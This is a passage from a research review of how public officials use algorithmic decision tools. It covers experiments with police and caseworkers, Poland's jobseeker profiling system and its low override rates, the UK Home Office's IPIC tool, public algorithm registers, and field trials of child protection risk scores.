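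About 400 officers received the survey, and 124 completed at least one case, which gave 294 responses in total. Officers rated their trust in each recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against officers' judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice in line with officers' judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers scored advice that fitted their judgement about 0.4 points higher than advice that went against it (p = .003). Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow AI when it confirms what they already think. But the average score for conflicting advice was still above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so officers did not simply distrust it.

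Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28 percent higher odds of choosing the recommended location, with a margin of error from almost no increase to about 60 percent. Trust may not have changed their choices, however, because an officer who already wanted to go to the motorway would probably both trust a recommendation to go there and choose that location, even if the recommendation had no influence.

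A comparison with officers who received no recommendation could have helped to distinguish between these possibilities. The researchers had included such a group, but they left it out of the analysis because it was not relevant to their preregistered hypotheses. The published analysis therefore shows which advice officers trusted, but not how many decisions the advice changed.

The cases also had no correct answer. Preferring the motorway could be a bias or sound professional knowledge, and experienced officers have good reason to doubt a system that has no track record and contradicts them. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers can correct a faulty system if its errors conflict with their judgement, but are unlikely to correct errors that match their own biases. They also conclude that officers may not drop those biases even when a fair system recommends otherwise.

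### Newer experiments with frontline staff

Petersen's *Decision-Support Systems at the Frontline* reports an experiment that surveyed 772 Danish caseworkers from 39 unemployment agencies. Predictions from a decision-support system changed both how caseworkers assessed clients and how they acted towards them. The effects depended on whether a client's situation was simple or complex.

Petersen also found that predictions usually made caseworkers less certain of their own assessments, even when the prediction agreed with them. This was unexpected, because agreement would normally be reassuring. Perhaps the prediction reminded caseworkers how hard it is to know what will happen to a client. An official can follow a tool while becoming less confident, so researchers should not treat confidence as a measure of reliance.

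Another experiment did find extra deference to AI, but only for errors in one direction. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked education experts to review student work that came with a deliberately inaccurate score. The score was either too harsh or too lenient, and was labelled as coming from a person or from AI. The researchers then measured how far each expert's revised mark was from an objective rating of the work.

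When the score was too harsh, which harmed the student, the error remaining after the experts' corrections was 22 percent larger under the AI label. When the score was too lenient, the remaining error was similar under both labels.

The difference in tasks may explain why this result seems to contradict the Dutch experiments. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed participants conflicting evidence and had them choose which source to believe. The education experts had to find the error by judging the student's work themselves. People may treat algorithms and human experts alike when the conflict is obvious, but check an algorithm less carefully than a human expert when finding the mistake takes effort. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by giving the same officials both kinds of task.

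### Whether explanations help

Explanations should help officials follow correct advice more often and wrong advice less often. An explanation that makes them follow both more often only makes the tool more persuasive.

The police experiment cannot distinguish between these effects, because its recommendations were neither right nor wrong. It measured only trust, and explanations raised that by an average of 0.13 points, which was not significant (95 percent confidence interval −0.13 to 0.40). The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, since the top of this interval is about as large as the effect of prior judgement. Selten and colleagues nevertheless consider prior judgement far more important than explanations.

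The researchers based the explanations on what officers had told them. The explanation that robbers flee by motorway therefore repeated something officers already knew and gave them no new fact with which to check the recommendation.

Selten and colleagues cite one earlier study in which explanations helped people spot an algorithm's mistakes and another in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect recommendations.

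The most common designs did poorly in the wider set of experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Explanations that listed the factors behind a recommendation or showed similar past cases had no effect on appropriate reliance. Telling people how uncertain the system was did not help either, and some experiments found that explanations increased over-reliance. Techniques that made people think harder did better. They included offering a second opinion and *cognitive forcing*, which means designing the screen so that people have to work on the problem themselves instead of just accepting the advice.

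Of the 22 experiments, 20 used lay participants, many of them recruited online for tasks outside their own work. Lay people may be unable to use an explanation that would help an official. The call screener in Allegheny County who knew that a child's father was in jail would have benefited from learning that the father's records had raised the score. An online volunteer would have no knowledge of the family to compare with that explanation.

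This suggests that an explanation is most useful when it gives an official something to check. A caseworker who sees a list of records can notice that one belongs to the wrong person, which would not be apparent from a general statement that the family's history raised the score. Gosciak and colleagues propose that chatbots quote the relevant passage of the rules so that caseworkers can confirm an answer, but they warn that busy staff may not have the time or motivation to do so.

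It is also unclear whether explanations make officials overconfident. Petersen's caseworkers became less certain, but in response to predictions rather than explanations of them. To find out, researchers would have to give officials both right and wrong advice, with and without explanations, and ask how sure they are of each decision. None of the experiments with officials described here did all of this.

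### What short experiments leave out

Most of these experiments used *vignettes*, short written cases in which participants say what they would do. Researchers can change one detail, keep the other facts the same for everyone, and attribute any difference in the answers to that detail. But the cases leave out much of what shapes decisions at work.

Survey experiments do not reproduce officials' workload. A participant has one case on the screen and usually no phone ringing. Even so, 37 percent of the Los Angeles caseworkers failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main analysis because caseworkers also face competing demands on their attention at work. This makes the results more realistic, but it does not show how the same people would behave at the end of a day with thirty families to see. Selten and colleagues point out that police officers often work in small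 teams and have to decide quickly. A survey completed alone cannot reproduce those conditions.

Vignette experiments also cannot measure how a tool affects people's lives, because the decisions have no real consequences. In the Dutch experiments, for example, no decision led to a teacher losing a job or a robber escaping. Grimon and Mills ran a trial with real families and found that hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 percent when screening teams had access to a tool.

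Consequences for the official can matter as much as consequences for the citizen. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses an experiment from 2013 and 2014 with 86 caseworkers and 3,183 real jobseekers in the public employment service of the Swiss canton of Fribourg. After first meeting a jobseeker, the caseworker estimated how long the person would be unemployed. A tool made its own prediction, but caseworkers saw it for only a randomly chosen half of the jobseekers. The agency hoped caseworkers would give more help to people at risk of long unemployment.

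About three months later, caseworkers gave a new estimate for 1,174 of the jobseekers. Their estimates had changed in both groups, and seeing the prediction made little additional difference. A researcher who calculated the weight on advice only for cases with a prediction would have attributed to the tool changes that came from what caseworkers had learned from the jobseekers in the meantime.

Caseworkers had good reason to give the tool little weight. Its predictions explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' own initial estimates explained 3.3 percent. About 60 percent of the tool's predictions pointed caseworkers in the right direction, but adopting its numbers would usually have been a mistake.

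The predictions still changed what caseworkers did, but in the opposite way from what the agency wanted. Caseworkers became more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month for people the tool predicted would find work quickly. They did not increase their efforts for people it predicted would be unemployed for a long time.

Arni and Körtner attribute this to fear of blame. Supervisors monitored how long jobseekers stayed unemployed. If the tool had predicted a quick return to work and the person was still unemployed months later, the caseworker would find it harder to argue that the case had been difficult. Extra meetings with promising jobseekers reduced that risk. Without the tool, caseworkers did not arrange more early meetings with people they themselves expected to find work quickly, which counts against the alternative explanation that they simply prefer easy cases. Fear of blame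 fits the results well, although Arni and Körtner infer it from the pattern of meetings. A vignette that asked only for a new estimate would have suggested that the tool had little effect.

Short experiments also reveal little about learning. The Los Angeles caseworkers did not adjust how often they agreed with their chatbot to how good it was over the course of 45 questions. Officials who use the same tool for years could learn where it fails, if they find out what happened in their cases, but they could also become complacent. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias occurs mainly in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems, such as aviation, where people have had time to get used to the software being right. The police officers in their experiment saw at most three recommendations from a system they had never used before.

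## Whether officials can overrule the tool in practice

From 2014 to 2019, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help each person could receive. Counsellors could reject the result, but they had to justify every rejection in writing, and the labour ministry counted the rejections. Participants in a survey experiment can reject advice without such consequences.

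### The Polish profiling system, step by step

Poland's 340 job centres belong to local government, so the Ministry of Labour and Social Policy could not tell them whom to help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, describe how the Ministry used its powers to propose laws and design the job centres' software to regain influence. Money was short, and in 2011 fewer than 13 percent of registered unemployed people received training, subsidised work or similar help. Just before the reform, about 90 percent of the registered unemployed belonged to groups with legal priority for this help, so the priority rules did little to determine who got it and counsellors had wide discretion.

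Polish job centres began profiling unemployed people on 27 May 2014, after a trial with almost 6,000 people in 24 centres, according to *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020). The law required job centres to set a person's profile immediately after registration, according to case documents from Poland's Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny).

The software used a questionnaire of 24 questions and filled in eight of the answers from the registration record, which included age, sex, education, work experience, disability, length of unemployment and any missed appointments or refused jobs.

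A counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018), counsellors asked open questions, such as what made it hard for the person to take up work, and then ticked the closest answers on a list. The Ministry advised them to hide the list because it feared that people would choose the answers that led to the help they wanted.

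The software then gave each answer, or combination of answers, between 0 and 8 points, where more points meant the person was less employable. It added the points into two totals, one for "distance from the labour market" and one for readiness to work, and multiplied them by set coefficients. It compared the result with fixed boundaries and recommended profile I, II or III. The counsellor could accept or refuse the recommendation, but had to type a justification for refusing.

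The table shows what depended on the result. The shares come from AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, a 2019 article by Jędrzej Niklas, and the time limits from Flaszyńska. The time limit is the longest period a person's individual return-to-work plan could cover.

| Profile | Employability, according to the score | Help available | Time limit | Share of unemployed people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Highest | Job placement, plus some profile II services if justified | 180 days | 2–5% |
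| II | Middle | The widest range, including training and subsidised work, if funds allowed | 540 days | About two thirds |
| III | Lowest | No regular programmes, only special or outsourced ones that hardly existed | 720 days | About 30% |

Internships made up 9.9 percent of the help that job centres gave people in profile II, but only 0.8 percent for profile III. Unemployed people had no administrative way to appeal against their profile, so they depended heavily on the counsellor to overrule a bad result.

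In June 2018, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified the data for profiling in a statute instead of leaving this to a ministerial regulation. Parliament abolished profiling in April 2019, and job centres stopped assigning profiles in mid-June. The ruling concerned data protection procedure, so it did not settle whether counsellors had real control over the result.

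The questionnaire remained as an optional aid. In January 2020, Flaszyńska asked every job centre whether it could still identify people who were far from finding work, and all 317 that replied said they could. A few had invented their own letter codes to replace the old profiles.

### How often counsellors refused the result

Counsellors changed the profile in 0.58 percent of cases, according to a 2015 ministry letter that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite. Yet 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. The two figures are compatible because there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014, so a rate of 0.58 percent amounts to between one and two changes per counsellor. Many counsellors therefore knew how to change a profile but hardly ever did.

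Other sources give slightly different rates. AlgorithmWatch reports that early statistics showed overrides in just under 1 in 100 cases. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put the rate below 4 percent, citing *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022). These figures do not strictly conflict, but few people would describe a rate of 0.58 percent as "below 4 percent". The 2022 article draws on ministry evaluations from as late as 2016, so overrides may have become more common after the first year. By any of these figures, counsellors accepted at least 96 percent of the results.

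### What a low override rate can prove

The override rate limits how many of a tool's errors officials can have corrected. Suppose the software profiles 1,000 people and gets 200 of them, or 20 percent, wrong. Counsellors override 1 percent of the results, or 10. Even if every override corrects an error, they have corrected 5 percent of the errors, and 190 people keep the wrong profile.

In general, if a share *e* of outputs is wrong and officials override a smaller share *r*, then:

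share of errors corrected ≤ r / e

The true share of errors that counsellors catch will be lower if some overrides are mistaken. If only half of the 10 overrides correct an error, counsellors have caught 2.5 percent of the errors and may have replaced five correct profiles with wrong ones.

With the same 20 percent error rate, counsellors could correct at most 2.9 percent of the tool's errors if they overrode it in 0.58 percent of cases, as in Poland, and at most 20 percent if they overrode it in 4 percent of cases.

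But the calculation depends on *e*, and nobody measured it in Poland. If the software had been wrong about only 0.5 percent of people, counsellors made more than enough overrides to correct every error. A low override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether officials have control. They may rarely override the tool because they can't or are afraid to, or because they have checked its results and agree with them.

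There are good reasons to doubt that the Polish software was almost always right. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that it failed basic methodological standards. Its data were unreliable, and its developers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions.

One of those assumptions was how many people should end up in each profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found internal documents showing that the Ministry aimed to put 60 percent of people in profile II and 20 percent in each of the others. In 2015, it quietly changed the targets to 70 percent and 15 percent. It expected this to affect the classification of more than 10 percent of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people, although their circumstances had not changed.

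This gives a rough minimum for the error rate. If each person had one correct profile, then whenever the two formulas classified someone differently, at least one of them was wrong. At least one formula was therefore wrong about more than 5 percent of all unemployed people. Overriding 0.58 percent of its results could have corrected at most about 12 percent of those errors. The estimate is weaker if some people had more than one defensible profile, which is possible because the law required only that help be "appropriate" to a person's needs.

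Job centres were also unhappy with the system, but their complaints do not clearly show that they disagreed with its classifications. In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 job centres, 44.6 percent said that profiling did not help them direct support better, and 87.8 percent objected to the list of help attached to each profile. A counsellor could agree that someone belonged in profile III and still think it wrong to deny that person training.

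Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) provide more direct evidence. Using interviews, documents and statistics, they found that counsellors were critical of the software but reluctant to override it. The counsellors sometimes accepted its results without agreeing with them.

An agency could estimate how often its staff disagree with a tool by having a second official assess a random sample of cases without seeing the output. If these officials disagreed with the tool in 15 percent of cases but their colleagues overrode it in only 1 percent, agreement alone would not explain the low override rate. The agency would still not know whether the tool or the officials were correct, but it would know that the officials' authority to decide was having little effect.

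### Four groups of factors that limit oversight

Much research attributes excessive reliance on software to the limits of human thinking, such as automation bias. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that this explanation neglects the conditions in which officials work. She uses the Polish case to identify four groups of factors that shape their oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The other studies of the Polish system provide examples of each, some of which fit more than one group.

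*Policy* includes the aims and rules behind a tool, and in Poland the aims conflicted. The Ministry left the final decision to counsellors but also wanted them to decide more uniformly, and later reported with satisfaction that the software's prompts had reduced the variation between them. The regulation listed 15 factors for counsellors to consider but didn't specify how much each mattered, so a counsellor who disagreed with the software had no clear legal standard for showing it was wrong.

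In its handbook, the Ministry also told counsellors that they could change a profile if a jobseeker's attitude did not seem to match the answers. This encouraged counsellors to look for dishonest jobseekers, but a faulty formula can also misclassify someone who answers honestly.

The most obvious organisational limit was time. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. In 2015, 69 percent of interviews took four minutes or less. One understaffed job centre processed 60 to 70 people a day. Counsellors often held interviews in shared offices, where people may have been unwilling to mention an addiction or an illness. AlgorithmWatch also reports that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

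Workload also gave counsellors a reason to accept a profile III result. They met some people in profile III only twice a year, but people in profile II as often as once a week. One counsellor called it "a big plus" not to have to look after the profile III group. A counsellor who changed a result from profile III to profile II would have had to write a justification and then take on more meetings.

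*Professionalism* covers officials' skills and how they see their job. Flaszyńska argues that the training did too little to explain that profiling should support counsellors' judgement, and that many counsellors treated profiling as a bureaucratic duty. Staff said they could not offer someone help because the profile did not allow it, although they had approved the profile themselves and could change it. Many also lacked training in interviewing, so they read out the questions mechanically and did not know how to respond when someone did not understand.

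Practice varied between job centres. AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer effectively made the decision in many areas, while in others counsellors treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment. All the job centres worked under the same law and used the same software, so the differences must have come from local management, working conditions or the counsellors themselves.

*Technology* includes what the software shows officials and what it prompts them to do. When a counsellor considered changing a profile, a message highlighted in green warned that the system recorded all such changes. The software did not show the formula, and the Ministry refused to publish it until a court ruled in 2016 that it was public information. A counsellor might therefore sense that a profile was wrong but be unable to tell which answer had caused the problem.

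Researchers cannot use the Polish evidence to rank the four groups. Every job centre had the warning, the justification requirement and the same legal rules, so there were no counsellors without these limits to compare against. Removing the warning might have made little difference to a counsellor with four minutes per interview.

### Control without an override

Counsellors could also influence a profile before the software calculated it, by deciding how to ask the questions and which answers to tick. Some only read the questions aloud. Others explained them in everyday language, and one experienced counsellor spoke of having to "steer" the conversation when asking what people would do to improve their chances of finding work. Counsellors sometimes skipped a question if they thought they already knew the answer.

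The handling of homelessness shows how much depended on these choices. Homelessness came up repeatedly in interviews, but it was not among the 22 possible answers to the question about obstacles to work. In one job centre, a counsellor ticked "too much competition" if the lack of an address seemed to be the only problem, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if the person was dirty. Another approach was to ask whether a listed obstacle, such as poor health, also applied. A third was to make sure the person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

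Conditional answers created a similar problem. Someone might be willing to commute three hours a day, but only for a good salary. The list had an option for accepting a long commute but no way to record the condition, so the counsellor had to decide whether the answer counted as a yes.

Data entry of this kind does not appear in the override rate. If a counsellor chooses answers that produce profile II and then accepts profile II, the system records agreement between the two. The 0.58 percent override rate therefore understates counsellors' influence. In the formula, a counsellor who chooses the answers well reduces *e*, the share of wrong results, without adding to *r*, the share of overrides. The evidence comes from interviews, so it shows that counsellors did this but not how often.

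This influence is a poor substitute for an open override. It leaves no written reason for anyone to review, and jobseekers could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked. It can also harm jobseekers, because a counsellor could assume that someone who had refused jobs was unmotivated and enter that as an answer without asking why the person had refused. Since the formula was hidden, even a well-meaning counsellor could not be sure that a particular answer would help. The call screener in Allegheny County who hesitated to enter too many allegations was in a similar position.

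Officials can also ignore an output, but only if nothing else depends on it. A Douglas County team can read out a score and carry on as planned, because the score has no legal effect. A Polish counsellor could not ignore a profile III classification, because the law excluded people in that group from regular programmes.

Counsellors had more freedom with the other two profiles, because there was not enough money to help everyone who qualified. The law allowed job centres to offer profile II services to people in profile I in exceptional cases. One manager told staff to use this exception for motivated people who were almost certain to complete a course, because they would raise the job centre's success rate and earn its staff bonuses. The manager called this "picking raisins". Staff accepted the software's classification but gave some of the limited help to people it had classified as needing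 little.

Officials have a third option, which is to pass the case to someone whom the tool restricts less, but this gives them some control only if the recipient has the time and authority to act. Counsellors could refer people in profile III to special programmes or outsourced services, some of which relied on cooperation with municipal social assistance centres. In practice there was rarely anywhere to send them, and Flaszyńska reports that the state audit office found municipalities uninterested in such joint work. Allegheny County's call screeners, by contrast, have a supervisor who can overturn a default decision to investigate.

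### When refusing takes more work than accepting

Even a little extra work can matter to an official with a long queue. If a written justification had taken a Polish counsellor two minutes, it would have made an average interview almost 40 percent longer. A counsellor who saw 60 people a day and rejected 12 of the tool's results would have spent 24 minutes on justifications, enough time for four or five more interviews.

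The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool has a similar imbalance. It recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. The Home Office described it to the ICO, the UK's information regulator, as part of its "Business Rules programme". The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents about the tool after a year of freedom of information requests. The training materials mention deportations, bail conditions and EU citizens' applications to stay in the country.

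According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Both differences favour the tool's recommendation. Privacy International argues that officials with demanding targets and a backlog may approve recommendations without examining them.

Requiring officials to explain why they rejected a recommendation can help developers learn where a tool fails and help managers check whether prejudice is behind the rejections. But if only rejections need an explanation, agreeing saves time. An agency could keep the benefits and reduce this imbalance by requiring a short explanation for a random sample of all decisions, whether the official accepted or rejected the recommendation. Officials might respond with stock phrases, but they would no longer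 save time by agreeing.

The documents show that rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting one, but they do not show how much this affects officials' decisions. Privacy International does not report how often officials reject recommendations or how often the recommendations are wrong. The Home Office also refused to tell the group exactly which decisions the tool covers. The ICO ruled on one complainant's request for documents about the tool and found that the Home Office had lawfully withheld the remaining passages to protect immigration controls.

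Computer Weekly reports that Privacy International has also filed a complaint about IPIC and a second tool, which concerns the electronic monitoring of migrants. The group argues that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The Home Office could test this by removing the explanation requirement for a random group of officials and comparing how often they and their colleagues rejected correct and incorrect recommendations. More rejections would not by themselves show an improvement, because officials might be rejecting more correct recommendations.

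### What a public register can establish

Some governments publish registers that describe the algorithms they use and the role of the officials who work with them. UK central government bodies have to publish a record of any tool that has a significant influence on decisions with public impact, according to the guidance *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*. There are exemptions, for example for national security. In a December 2024 press release, *New records detail how AI helps government make quick, accurate decisions*, the government wrote that whenever civil servants use such tools to make quicker decisions, the records show that trained staff "remain behind the ultimate decision-making process".

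A department's public statement that an official makes the decision is useful evidence of formal control. It commits the department to that arrangement, and someone who receives an automated refusal can quote it in a complaint. Auditors can also use it to identify whom to ask about a decision.

The statement does not show that officials have effective control. The Polish Ministry could truthfully have published the same statement while counsellors were changing 0.58 percent of profiles in interviews of about five minutes. "Trained" is also vague, since it could cover a lesson as brief as the one Allegheny County's staff remembered. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues more broadly against relying on such oversight.

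*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), a Dutch study, examined how much people could learn about a tool from its entry in a register. The tool helps municipal caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits by applying the written eligibility rules to an applicant's data. The register describes the data, the relevant laws, the complaints procedure and the caseworkers' discretion over the final decision. It also records that the city has assessed the tool's effects on privacy and fundamental rights.

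The researchers then held workshops and interviews with eight people from the municipality, civil society organisations and ombudsmen's offices, and asked them to map how the tool fitted into the wider system. The participants helped identify hazards that the researchers could not have found from the register alone, such as citizens losing benefits they were entitled to or being unable to contest a wrong decision.

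These were possible hazards, and the study did not measure how often they occurred. The municipal participants in de Troya and colleagues' study managed the tool or oversaw the city's algorithms, so the study offers little evidence about how caseworkers use their discretion. It does show that an accurate description of an official's powers can leave out the circumstances in which those powers fail.

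De Troya and colleagues also cite research which found that having to complete a register can prompt agencies to take stock of their tools and identify risks. A register would be more informative about control if agencies added how often officials override each tool, how long they spend on a case and what they have to do to reject an output. Agencies could also publish the results of checks in which officials assessed cases without seeing the tool's advice. Some of this information may already exist. In Poland, for example, the Ministry collected figures on overrides and interview times.

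## Field studies of risk scores in child protection

Override rates and interview times measure how officials work with a tool, but not whether anyone is better off because of it. To find out, researchers have to compare people's outcomes in cases where officials had the tool's output with outcomes in similar cases where they did not. They have done this with child protection scores in at least five US counties, and officials kept the final say in all five.

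### Fewer injuries without more investigations

The most detailed evidence about children comes from the trial that Grimon and Mills ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. It covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. When someone first reported a household during the trial, software randomly set whether the screening team could open the household's score. This setting also applied to any later reports, so control families continued to go through the ordinary process without a score.

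Teams could choose whether to open the score. They recorded it in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where they had access to it, and they probably opened it in more, because a team could look at a score and forget to write it down. Access to the score did not change the share of reported families that the county investigated, which was about 30 percent.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records. An agency's own records of abuse depend partly on which families it chooses to visit, but a hospital records a child's broken arm whether or not the agency visits the family. They counted six kinds of hospital visit that often accompany maltreatment, including visits for injuries, drug exposure and emergencies that ordinary care could have prevented. They started counting 30 days after the report, because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit.

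Children in the control group had an average of 0.166 injury admissions. Access to the score lowered this by 0.034, or 21 percent (p = 0.068). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent, so the true effect could be large or close to zero. An earlier version of the paper found a fall of 29 percent among children reported in the first year of the trial, whose hospital records covered a longer period. The researchers had not registered this subsample in advance and now use the full sample.

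The other five kinds of visit also became less common, though none of the six changes was significant at the 5 percent level. An index combining all six measures fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the measures in advance but not the method of combining them, so this result deserves slightly less confidence than its p-value suggests. The index was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children whom the county removed from home during the trial than for other children, a difference about nine times the effect of the risk score.

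For 11 percent of the children assigned to the score group in the trial, the team tried to open the score but the system was temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about as well as the control group, as one would expect if the benefit came from seeing the score.

### How a score can help when teams do not follow it

At every score, teams with the score investigated almost the same share of children as teams without it. If the benefit had come from teams following the score, their investigations should have shifted towards high-scoring children.

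Grimon and Mills argue that teams instead became better at choosing among families with similar scores. Their main test includes only children whom teams decided not to investigate. Because no investigator visited these children, any difference in their later harm reflects the teams' choice of whom not to investigate. When teams had the score, these children's harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. Among the children whom teams did investigate, the share with an injury that the agency discovered rose from about 6 to 11 percent. The investigators had not seen the score, so it probably did not make them look harder.

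The teams' notes suggest how this happened. Teams with the score mentioned siblings or custody 4.1 percentage points more often (p = 0.059) and used words about timing, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", 4.3 points more often (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills conclude that the score, by summarising a family's history, let teams pay more attention to facts it did not contain, especially changes in the family. For example, a team that sees a score of 18 already knows that the family has a long record, so it can spend its time asking whether the latest call is about the same problem or a new one, such as a violent partner who moved in last week.

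Almost all the reduction in harm occurred in complicated cases, defined as those in which the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes or the child had recently been in hospital. This fits the explanation, since extra attention can do little for a case that is already clear.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence that harm fell. A team can write "new" more often without thinking better about what is new. Grimon and Mills also acknowledge that any number on the screen might have reminded teams to consider the family's history.

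There is also a good reason not to investigate simply by score. The score estimates how likely a removal is, but a team needs to know how much an investigation would help:

benefit of a visit = risk of harm without the visit − risk of harm with it

Suppose one child has a 40 percent risk of harm, which another visit would reduce only to 38 percent because a social worker is already involved. A second child has a 15 percent risk, which a visit would reduce to 5 percent. The first child should get the higher score, but a visit would reduce the second child's risk by five times as many percentage points. This is plausible in the Colorado county, where, within the previous year, staff had investigated 30 percent of the children with the top score.

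### Would the score do better alone?

Researchers call people and software *complementary* when they do better together than either does alone. The Colorado trial directly compared staff who had the score with staff who did not. It could not include a group in which the score alone decided, because state law requires some investigations and rules out others regardless of the score.

Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They sorted the control group into four sets:

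| | The rule investigates | The rule does not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Staff investigated | Use the child's actual outcome | Use the actual outcome, assuming that skipping the visit does no harm |
| Staff did not investigate | Subtract an assumed benefit of a visit | Use the child's actual outcome |

The assumption in the top right cell favours the rule, because some of those children would presumably have suffered without a visit. Nobody knows the benefit in the bottom left cell, so the researchers tried a wide range of values. For any benefit below one standard deviation, which they consider the realistic range, staff with the score had better results than the rule, even in this best case for the rule.

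However, the difference was not statistically significant. The exercise gives no reason to expect that automation would have done better, but it does not firmly establish that staff using the score would do better than the score alone.

An earlier version of the paper also examined a milder rule, under which staff would have to investigate every child with a score of 20. The rule would have increased the county's investigations by a fifth, but staff with the score were already preventing most of the harm it targeted. Without the tool, the rule might have helped, because top-scoring children whom staff screened out went on to have a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. With the tool, the figure was 0.44 lower (p = 0.071), even though staff screened out about the same share of these children.

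Haim and Vaithianathan are more supportive of stronger rules. In the county they studied, the score predicted later removals better than staff decisions did, and they suggest that agencies could investigate high-scoring reports unless the team gives reasons not to. But the developers built the score to predict removals, whereas staff were judging new allegations, so the comparison does not show that staff judged them badly.

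### Small effects that faded

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a risk score in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, screening teams that met in the morning could see the score but afternoon teams could not. The data cover October 2020 to September 2023 and include about 130,000 observations, each for one child in one report.

Morning and afternoon teams cannot simply be compared with each other. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 percent of cases and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average risk score was the same. Perhaps different kinds of report arrive overnight. The usual solution is a *difference-in-differences* estimate, which compares how much each group changed:

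effect = (morning after − morning before) − (afternoon after − afternoon before)

Suppose the share of cases investigated fell from 50 to 48 percent among morning teams and rose from 36 to 37 percent among afternoon teams. The estimated effect is −2 − 1 = −3 percentage points. Subtracting one change from the other removes any constant difference between the two groups and any change that affected both equally, such as a new state policy. The estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

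The method also requires data on both groups from before the launch, but the county's older timestamps were too unreliable to separate morning meetings from afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan describe their design as difference-in-differences in the abstract, but write in the discussion that the timestamps made such an estimate impossible. Their results therefore rely heavily on statistical adjustments for the supervisor, the date and the type of case.

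After the launch, teams used the score in 4,424 of the 12,243 observations from screening meetings. If all 4,424 were in the morning, teams used the score about three-quarters of the time when it was available, close to the rate in Colorado.

The overall effect on investigations was small and mostly not significant. The paper is inconsistent about low-risk cases. According to the abstract and discussion, access to the score reduced investigations of them, but one sentence in the results attributes the effect to higher investigation rates for low-risk and very-low-risk cases. The regressions mostly support a reduction. After all adjustments, cases in the low-risk band were about 9 percentage points less likely to be investigated when teams used the score, and about 4 points less likely when it was merely available.

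The effect on high-risk cases is also uncertain. The abstract reports none, but the paper's estimates imply that teams investigated cases in the "high" band about 5 percentage points more often when the score was available.

The county also has two kinds of investigation, and with the score some low-risk cases moved from the formal kind to a lighter assessment. This can matter to a parent as much as the decision to investigate, because a formal investigation that confirms an allegation usually puts the person responsible on a state register, which can bar them from certain jobs.

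The study provides little evidence on whether children were safer. In one comparison, 56 percent of children had another report within two years if the team had used the score, compared with 51 percent if it had not. In another, with a larger sample, using the score was associated with a rate of new reports 3 percentage points lower. Teams chose when to use the score, and neither comparison accounts for this, so the two groups of children may have differed from the start.

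Any effects of the score were strongest in the first months and then weakened, although teams opened it more often over time. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff may have absorbed the score's lessons or learned to disregard it, or that its predictions became less accurate. If staff absorbed its lessons, they would make better decisions even without looking at it, but if they disregarded it, they would decide as they did before it was introduced. In the Colorado trial, harm fell by similar amounts for children reported in each of the first three quarters. It did not fall for those reported in the last quarter, but these children had little time to accumulate hospital visits before the data ended.

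The Douglas County trial, which Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2022) describe in *Does Access to an Algorithmic Decision-Making Tool Change Child Protective Service Caseworkers' Investigation Decisions?*, also found modest effects on decisions. Grimon and Mills report that teams with the score had slightly shorter discussions. Eiermann and colleagues report that these teams were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

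The trial detected no effect on children, but it could not show whether the score made a difference to them. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and the researchers randomised teams and days instead of families, so a family could get a new assignment with each report. If each report had a one-half chance of reaching a team that saw the score, a family with three reports had a 7 in 8 chance of having its score seen at least once. Few frequently reported families would then have remained true controls.

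### High scores that did change decisions

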